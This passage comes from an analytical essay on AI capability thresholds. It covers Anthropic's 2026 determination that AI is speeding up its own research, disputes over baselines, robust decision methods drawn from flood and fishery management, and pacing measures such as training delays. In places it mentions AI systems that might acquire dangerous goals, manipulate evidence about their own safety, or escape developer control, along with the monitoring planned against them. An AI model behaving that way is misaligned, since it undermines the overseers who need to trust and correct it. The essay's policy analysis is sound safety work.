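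*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a third explanation. In a reply to METR's report, nostalgebraist points out that the industry's 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Its reasoning models improved about twice as fast as its earlier ones and took the lead, while Anthropic's own trend did not change until late 2025. If so, an industry baseline from March 2024 to October 2025 already includes much of the faster pace, so comparing against it would give a smaller acceleration.

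The rate that Anthropic would expect without AI's help is an even harder baseline. By METR's figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would therefore run at 1.18 times the old rate. Actual progress is 1.6 times as fast as that, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project calculated. If AI's share stayed the same, the total acceleration would have to reach about 2.7, near the top of METR's interval, for AI to double the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect.

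Cotra leaves this comparison out of her summary of the policy. She describes the condition as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and on that reading she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy requires that automation explain a "substantial" part of the doubling, which supports her reading because it implies that other causes may explain the rest. But the policy mentions both rates, and only one of them is close to having doubled.

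The observed baseline could also move. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI. If such causes had made progress 1.3 times as fast for three generations of models, that rate would become the baseline, and progress at 1.9 times the old baseline would be only about 1.5 times the new one. The policy doesn't define a generation, so Anthropic could argue either way about whether the faster period had lasted long enough.

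### A jump, a slope or both

After Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some analysts thought that a single large model had produced a one-off gain. Scores for public models still fit this explanation. Mowshowitz reports that scores for the internal models in METR's chart don't, because they continue to rise faster than the old trend after the jump.

However, a jump combined with a faster trend fits well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart and found that the data matched a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. In METR's fit, the later slope is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025.

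The policy works badly in this case because it is based on total progress in a year. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a doubling means 30 points. A slope 1.63 times the old one gives 24.5 points, and a jump of six points would bring the year's total to 30.5. The first year would count as a doubling, but the second would fall short without another jump.

The table gives the acceleration under each reading.

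| What the analyst compares | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's AECI slope before and after October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same scores under METR's other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Slopes before and after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Actual progress and progress without AI, if AI's share is 80% | 1.6 |
| Slopes with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

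None of these central estimates reaches two, but the first and second are so close to it that the difference means little. Someone who wanted to declare the threshold met, or not met, could find a defensible method for doing so. The policy would be harder to manipulate if it specified the index, the models and the baseline period in advance.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The causal condition is easier to satisfy than the numerical one, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which rules out one of the alternatives the policy lists. The remaining alternative is other changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

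According to nostalgebraist, one such change may be enough to produce a faster trend. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 came with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's speed-up a year later was about as large and also led to a roughly straight line, so Anthropic may simply have made the same change later.

METR's account partly agrees, because it also attributes some of the late-2025 acceleration to causes other than AI. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. Cotra understands METR to mean that AI automation is now the main reason capabilities are still improving so quickly, but the reasons for this conclusion are redacted. OpenAI's faster trend also lasted well beyond its first reasoning models, so persistence alone is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

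If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic might still meet the causal condition, since automation could plausibly have contributed substantially. It would be much less likely to meet the third condition, that a continuing trend leads to further acceleration. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, whereas if AI is doing the research, each better model can speed up work on the next. The third condition best separates the two explanations, but past scores provide the least evidence about it.

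### Evidence that arrives late

In METR's analysis, the slope changed in October 2025, 13 months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate, so by the time of the declaration they were almost a year ahead of the old trend.

Some delay was unavoidable. In the earlier monitoring example, a control chart took six to eight months to detect a doubled slope, and telling it apart from a single jump took twelve. Anthropic's change was almost the same size, and METR finished its work in the twelfth month. But Anthropic had other indicators and also internal models that outsiders could not see, so it should have been able to decide somewhat sooner.

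Benchmark scores measure the acceleration fairly directly, but they lag behind the research because a company must first develop a method, train a model with it and test the result. In its filing, Anthropic described much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". Evidence from the research itself comes sooner, but so far it has been a poor guide to the size of the acceleration. The amount of code overstates productivity, which in turn overstates progress, and METR had found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence.

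The best argument for letting Anthropic act on what it expects is that requiring an observed doubling could have let the company wait for several more models while the measurements moved between 1.6 and 2. Anthropic avoided that delay by making its determination in November, though it may have done so before any doubling on the stricter baselines. Because the threshold is supposed to warn of runaway acceleration, it is better to trigger it somewhat early than late.

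### Who can check an expectation?

The disputes over slopes and baselines can't refute a determination that rests on future models, or do much to support it. Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date, so nobody will be able to tell later whether the forecast was right. The EU Code's forecasts are easier to hold a company to because they give estimated dates.

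METR saw forecasts of a future model's results during its eleven weeks at Anthropic but could not discuss them. Under the policy, at least 200 employees must receive each unredacted risk report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Those employees can compare the forecasts with later models, but the public has to rely on them to speak up about the company they work for. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

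Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It had less reason to avoid declaring a threshold met than under its older policies, because doing so no longer risked a mandatory pause. Reporting faster research in a prospectus can also attract investors. As 杨 observes, Anthropic's disclosures supported its claim to a technical advantage, but in them the company also warned that new safety constraints might slow its business. These incentives don't make the determination false, and a company that misleads investors about a risk can face legal consequences, but they are a reason to want an outside check on the forecast.

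### What the threshold required

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to do five things. It will pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It will assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings and trying to defeat Anthropic's own tests. It plans for its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. It will publish its progress and findings in risk reports, with review by at least one independent outside party.

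These are substantial projects, but the policy sets no deadline for completing them after a determination. Many of the plans come from the company's safety roadmap, which contains public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed before. A determination about future models does not trigger this requirement. The next regular risk report is due in February 2027, about six months after the August one.

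The more demanding measures are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. This would probably require security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels. The developer should make a similar argument about malicious insiders, and its controls should apply even to the chief executive. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems might by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so the analysis should consider whether they have manipulated it.

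Two binding rules depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as crossing this same threshold. The first requires outside review of significantly redacted risk reports. Anthropic has not yet said that any current model qualifies as highly capable, so the company-wide determination doesn't clearly trigger this rule. The second commits Anthropic to delay development, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The company could therefore meet the threshold and keep training at the same pace, although it chose to delay its next large training run later that month.

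The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. In November, Anthropic had no such earlier threshold for automated research. When its models were progressing 1.5 or 1.7 times as fast as before, the existing threshold required it only to continue its assessments.

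## How can a policy be designed for a trend that may break?

Anthropic's November determination rested on a forecast that outsiders can't check. A policy depends less on such forecasts if it gives acceptable results whether progress continues, speeds up or stops. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a way to find policies like this. Analysts use computers to test each candidate policy against many possible futures and find where it fails, "not to make better predictions".

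### Three futures for one developer

Three scenarios can show how the main designs differ. Suppose a developer's best model is 24 points below a capability threshold and gains one point a month. The developer tests every three months, and its safeguard takes six months to build. If growth continues at this rate, the model reaches the threshold in month 24. If growth doubles in month 12 because the developer adopts a new training method, the model reaches it in month 18. If progress stalls in month 12, the model stays 12 points below the threshold.

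The safety-margin formula, leaving out the elicitation gap, gives a margin of nine points at the old growth rate. A test in month 15 shows that the model is within that margin, so the developer starts work on the safeguard and has it ready in month 21. That is three months early if growth continues at the old rate and three months late if the rate doubles. If progress stalls in month 12, the developer never starts work on the safeguard.

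A stall after the trigger would cause a false alarm, leaving the developer with a safeguard it doesn't need. If a stall is equally likely at any time in the 24 months, nine in 24 stalls (38%) would come after the trigger.

### Seven ways to change the rule

The simplest remedy is a margin sized for the fastest plausible growth. For growth of two points a month, the margin is 18 points, and the developer starts work on the safeguard in month 6. The safeguard is ready in time in every future considered, but the developer pays for it up to a year before it is useful, and 75% of stalls cause a false alarm. Someone must also decide what counts as plausible. If growth had been four times the old rate from the beginning, the safeguard would still be three months late.

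A developer can instead keep the nine-point margin and add other triggers, any one of which is enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) combines three triggers for reports to a project's leaders: a regular date, a set rise in effective compute, and the appearance of a listed capability. An extra trigger helps only if it fires before the others. In the example, a trigger for faster progress would not help, because it would fire in month 15, when a test first shows a gain of six points instead of three, and the ordinary trigger fires on the same test. A trigger for the new training method would fire in month 12, and the safeguard would be ready just in time.

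Each added trigger adds false alarms. If the training-method trigger has a 20% chance of firing unnecessarily, the share of stalls that cause a false alarm rises from 38% to 50%. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the harm by setting reporting thresholds well below pause thresholds, so that a false alarm leads only to a report.

If a developer must show that its model has not reached the threshold, it has to start work on the safeguard when its tests become inconclusive. Suppose the tests can't rule out a crossing once the model is within 15 points of the threshold. The developer then starts in month 9, and the safeguard is ready in month 15. The developer has a useful incentive to improve its tests, because better tests let it start later, but it can also start later by accepting weaker evidence.

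Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related duty, under which a company must convince auditors before deploying a model that it will not cause harm. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while the company pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection is weaker against a duty to show that a model lacks an ability, since failing an easy task is good evidence that it does. But Anthropic had such a duty until February 2026 and replaced it after it had become hard to rule out that its models had the relevant abilities.

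More frequent testing would remove only part of the delay. With monthly tests, the developer notices in month 14 instead of month 15 that growth has doubled, and the safeguard is still two months late. Even continuous testing would leave it six weeks late, because most of the delay comes from the six months it takes to build the safeguard.

Building most of the safeguard before any trigger fires shortens the delay after the trigger. If only one month's work remains, the safeguard is ready in month 16, two months before the faster model reaches the threshold. The safeguard doesn't affect users until the developer switches it on. The five months of early work are wasted if no model reaches the threshold or the threat turns out to be a different one.

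Under a fixed waiting period, the developer may not use a new model for a set time after training it. A 90-day wait delays harm from using the first dangerous model until month 21, when the safeguard is ready, instead of month 18. The rule needs no forecast or capability test, but it delays every model, including harmless ones. It also doesn't protect against theft, because the weights already exist during the wait.

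The last design makes the others less burdensome if progress slows. A developer with the 18-point margin might review the safeguard after six months without progress, which in the third future means suspending it in month 18. The risk is that the developer mistakes a temporary lull for a lasting stall. If it had held the review after three months without progress, it would have relaxed the rule during the 15-week gap between ECI records, even though the faster trend was continuing. If the reviewers can't agree, a rule with an expiry date lapses, while a rule with a review date stays in force.

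| Design | Growth continues | Growth doubles | Growth stalls in month 12 | Stalls that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-point margin, quarterly tests | 3 months early | 3 months late | Not built | 38% |
| Margin for doubled growth | 12 months early | 6 months early | Built, never needed | 75% |
| Several triggers | 3 months early | Just in time | Not built | 50% |
| Duty to show the threshold is not reached | 9 months early | 3 months early | Built, never needed | 63% |
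| Monthly tests | 3 months early | 2 months late | Not built | 38% |
| Most of the safeguard built in advance | 8 months early | 2 months early | Mostly built, never switched on | 38%, with the early work wasted in every stall |
| 90-day wait before use | 6 months early | Just in time | Not built, but every model waits | 38% |
| Margin for doubled growth, with a review | 12 months early | 6 months early | Built, suspended in month 18 | 75%, but temporary |

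The designs differ more when progress jumps. If the model gained 12 points at once in month 12, it would reach the threshold that month. The safeguard would be ready only under the 18-point margin. It would be a month late if built mostly in advance and six months late under the original rule.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

If the developer knew how likely each future was, it could choose the design with the best average outcome. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) develops methods for cases where nobody knows these probabilities. Lempert (2015) sums up the aim as finding strategies that are robust rather than optimal and that adapt to new information.

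Regret, one common measure of robustness, is the difference between a policy's loss in some future and the loss of the best available policy in that future. Suppose each month that a safeguard runs before it is needed adds one unit of loss, and each month that it is late adds ten. Suppose also that in a stall, the developer gives up on the safeguard in month 24. The table gives the regret for three of the designs.

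| Design | Growth continues | Growth doubles | Growth stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-point margin | 0 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Margin for doubled growth | 9 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Duty to show the threshold is not reached | 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The nine-point margin is the best of the three options in two futures and by far the worst in the third. If a doubling and a stall each have a 20% chance, its average loss is exactly the same as the duty's. But the earlier estimate of the yearly chance of a break ranged from 5% to 47%, which is too wide to choose between them by average loss. A developer that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose the duty.

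The method still requires a value for the harm. If a late month counted as only three units, the largest regret of the nine-point margin would be 6, and that margin would become the best choice.

Analysts can also calculate how fast the trend must rise for each design to fail. In the example, the nine-point margin fails if the rate in month 12 rises above 1.33 points a month. The safeguard built mostly in advance fails above 3 points a month, and the duty fails above 4. The central estimates of recent speed-ups in AI run from 1.4-fold to about twofold. Any speed-up in that range would have caused the nine-point margin to fail, but not the other two designs.

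### Signposts for a rising sea

Planners of flood defences face a similar problem because they don't know how fast the sea will rise, and a barrier can take decades to build. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, the 2013 paper that introduced a widely used method, proposes that planners commit to short-term actions and set up a framework for later ones.

Under this method, planners find the conditions, such as a certain sea level, in which the present defences stop being good enough. They then count back by the lead time of the next measure to find the latest moment they can decide on it. The plan refers to a sea level instead of a year, so if the sea rises faster, the decision comes sooner without anyone rewriting the plan. A capability threshold works the same way. In both cases the lead time is in years or months, so to count back, planners still need to estimate how fast the sea level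 or capability is rising.

Planners watch indicators called signposts to know when a decision is near, and each signpost has a value that serves as a signal. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes signposts for outside conditions, such as sea level, from signposts for performance, such as flood damage, which shows how well the defences work. Outside conditions usually give an earlier and clearer signal because fewer other things affect them, but performance is more convincing to the people who have to pay. In AI, the share of research that models do would be an outside condition, and the score on a test of dangerous capabilities is closer to performance.

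The Dutch programme has several ways to get a signal sooner. Its experts watch the global average sea level as well as the level on the Dutch coast, where local variation hides the trend. They count the alarms that warn operators a storm barrier may need to close, because alarms are more frequent than closures. They also combine measurements from ten rivers. An AI developer could likewise count near misses, such as attempts in which a model completes all but one step of a dangerous task.

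Haasnoot and colleagues also tell planners to list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they proved false. The Dutch plan assumes that the Rhine can never bring more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because above that it would flood in Germany first. Higher German dikes could make this false, so developments upstream are a signpost too. An AI policy could treat its assumed rate of progress the same way. If a developer writes down that it expects a model to gain one point a month, and the model gains six points in a quarter instead of three, the developer should set a new margin even if the model is still far from the threshold.

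There is little evidence so far on whether such signals lead to action in time. A group of ten experts warned the Dutch programme that sea-level rise might accelerate beyond its scenarios. Haasnoot and colleagues report that, as of 2018, the warning had led to more research but had not sped up or changed the plan. Some people involved had doubted that the country needed a monitoring system, because it already updated its plans every six years.

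A later review, *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024), examined 238 papers. Of these, 167 had a case study, but only 68 of the case studies involved the people affected, and involving them doesn't show that a plan resulted. The review cites a survey of 61 coastal regions that found something like adaptive pathways in eight.

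A better example is the Environment Agency's flood plan for London and the Thames estuary, which includes regular reviews of sea level and other indicators. In its 2023 update, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, which left 27 years for the work. AI developers would have months, and the pace of AI progress could double from one year to the next, unlike the rate of sea level rise.

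### Catch limits for fish

Fisheries have a longer record of triggers that governments could act on or ignore. The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 requires states to set a limit for each stock, agree in advance on what they will do as the stock approaches it, and be more cautious when information is poor.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the North Atlantic, has a formula for that caution:

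Bₚₐ = Bₗᵢₘ × e^(1.645σ)

Bₗᵢₘ is the weight of adult fish below which the stock may fail to reproduce properly, Bₚₐ is the precautionary level, and σ is the typical error in the estimate of that weight, on a logarithmic scale. If scientists estimate the stock at exactly Bₚₐ, there is a 5% chance that it is below Bₗᵢₘ. Bₚₐ is 1.39 times Bₗᵢₘ when σ is 0.2 and 1.93 times Bₗᵢₘ when σ is 0.4, so the margin widens by a known amount as the measurements get worse. None of the AI policies described earlier has a formula like this.

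The standard ICES rule also responds gradually. Below a trigger level, the advised fishing pressure falls in proportion to the stock, so a stock at 80% of that level gets 80% of the normal pressure. A small error in the stock estimate therefore causes only a small error in the response. By contrast, a one-point difference around a developer's trigger decides whether it has to do everything the policy requires or nothing, which gives people a reason to dispute that point.

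Governments have often failed to act on scientists' advice. In the late 1980s, Canadian scientists discovered that they had been overestimating the northern cod stock off Newfoundland. They advised a catch limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set it at 235,000. It closed the fishery in July 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Part of the problem was that trawlers' catches were a misleading indicator. They stayed good because the trawlers could find where the remaining fish gathered.

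That was before the precautionary rules, but the rules alone did not solve the problem. In 2002 the trigger worked, and ICES advised catching no North Sea cod the following year, but ministers compromised and allowed 27,300 tonnes.

The United States went further and, since 2007, has barred its regional fishery councils from setting catch limits above the level their scientific committees recommend. The government counts about 50 stocks that have recovered since 2000. Other measures and good luck contributed, and some recoveries began before the law changed, but the contrast with the North Sea suggests that it matters who has final authority over catch limits.

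### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, 20 days after Anthropic declared that its threshold for faster progress had been met, its chief executive announced two fixed delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones.

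Amodei's reason for the longer delay was that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for its weights than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company is moving over 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters.

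Amodei still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes AI can be safe and bring great benefits. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is the minimum, and the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety in January.

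In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay gains only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the project estimates that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

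Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait per model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is so small because the company can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly behind the newest. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently confirm its estimates. All these figures also come from wide distributions.

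The small numbers measure the delay to AI progress in general, but Anthropic's stated purpose was narrower. If the company needs six more weeks to secure the cluster on which it trains its next model, a six-week delay would let it finish in time to protect that model, just as it would for the late safeguard in the invented example. Whether this happens depends on how much security the company can add by January, which outsiders can't yet judge.

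A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replies that the company has also moved researchers away from capabilities work, which is a sacrifice. Neither had evidence about the company's original schedule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Even if there were six more generations of models during a takeoff, as he assumes, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

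Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimates this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the later milestone by three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimate rests on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone must decide which models qualify, and a company could release its gains in many small steps.

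annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a more precise design. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and the wait runs from that day. Until it ends, the developer may only test the model for safety or continue to train it. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to find. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a patched model is needed to stop a harmful one. The wait doesn't block the training of the next version, since that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

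One advantage of a 14-day wait is that it applies to the first model after a trend breaks, before anyone has detected the break. But the wait doesn't lengthen when progress speeds up. If progress goes from one point a month to two, the wait covers a full point of progress instead of half a point, so testers have the same time to examine a bigger step.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) by a year. Such a cap slows progress far more than the waits do, but it costs the companies more and requires auditors to verify how the companies use their computers.

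### Margins under competition

A company that sets its own safety margin can also shrink it, and competition gives it a reason to. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic's history supports this description, since its promises to delay now depend on what its competitors do.

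However, competition threatens some designs more than others. Building a safeguard takes money and staff, but the company can keep training in the meantime, whereas a company that pauses falls behind its competitors. Anthropic gave up its mandatory pause, but it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards early, as a precaution. Building safeguards early should therefore survive competition better than a rule that requires a pause, though one company's behaviour is thin evidence.

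A law that binds all domestic competitors can remove part of the pressure. The American fishery rules show that a legal limit can hold where ministers would have compromised, as long as people with no stake in the catch make the judgment. Fixed waits are even easier to enforce, because an auditor only has to check a date. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but expects disputes over its use, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

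No national law binds foreign companies. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait fits within that lead, but a one-year delay would use up all of it. Westover argues that the lead is safer than it looks, because much Chinese progress follows American progress and would slow down with it. Lifland accepts that a domestic slowdown can gain some time, but thinks that reaching very low risk would require slowing down for many years, and therefore probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, the designs in the table can protect against a late safeguard, but they can't provide enough time to solve a problem that takes years.

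### Safeguards against the wrong threat

A developer that builds early has to guess what it is building for. Filters against questions about pathogens are useless if the first dangerous ability is hacking. The cost-loss rule can take this into account. If the chance that the safeguard fits the threat is q, starting early pays when

p > C/(q × H)

If C/H is 0.7% and the chance of a fit is one in four, p must exceed 2.8% instead of 0.7%. The objection therefore raises the threshold for early work, but in many cases a plausible p would still exceed it.

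Adaptive plans begin with actions that planners are unlikely to regret in any future, and leave specialised ones until a signal arrives. Protection against theft and monitoring of a company's own AI agents belong in the first group, because they are useful against almost every threat. Most of what Anthropic did during its delay was of this kind. The 18,000 security issues, for example, would have needed fixing whichever dangerous ability came first. A developer can leave specific filters until later because they usually take less time to prepare.

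Early work can also limit later options. A company that spends two years adapting its systems to one security design may be slow to change when attackers find a way around that design. Flood planners have the same worry about large barriers and prefer measures they can extend in steps.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Some critics would spend the money on making society harder to damage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) divide the possible measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. They point out that controlling capabilities becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced models, and that such control prevents good uses along with bad ones.

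Resilience can serve the same purpose as extra margin, without anyone having to predict the break. Suppose governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and improve their detection of outbreaks, so that a model must be six points more capable to cause a catastrophe. In the future where growth doubles, the model reaches this higher threshold in month 21, whereas it would have reached the original one in month 18. The developer's safeguard, with its ordinary nine-point margin, is also ready in month 21.

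If resilience cut the loss to a tenth of its size, the cost-loss limit would rise tenfold, for instance from 0.7% to 7%. The developer would then start early much less often and cause fewer false alarms, which would address one of the main complaints about precautionary policies.

But these measures also have lead times. In the example, governments would have to finish them by month 18, and public programmes rarely take less than 18 months. Governments must also predict which defences most deserve the money, such as whether to fund DNA screening over the protection of power stations, although they don't need to know when a model will be able to design a pathogen. And some dangers have no good known defence. For example, an AI system that escapes its developer's control could look for weaknesses that the defenders had not considered.

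*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) connects the two approaches by letting AI development go faster when security and resilience are good and slowing it when they are not. In flood planning, a higher dike moves the point at which the next measure is needed. A capability threshold could move in the same way, going up when outside tests show that a defence works and coming back down if it fails. This would give developers who want to proceed a reason to pay for public defences, but also a reason to exaggerate how well those defences work, so someone else would have to run the tests.
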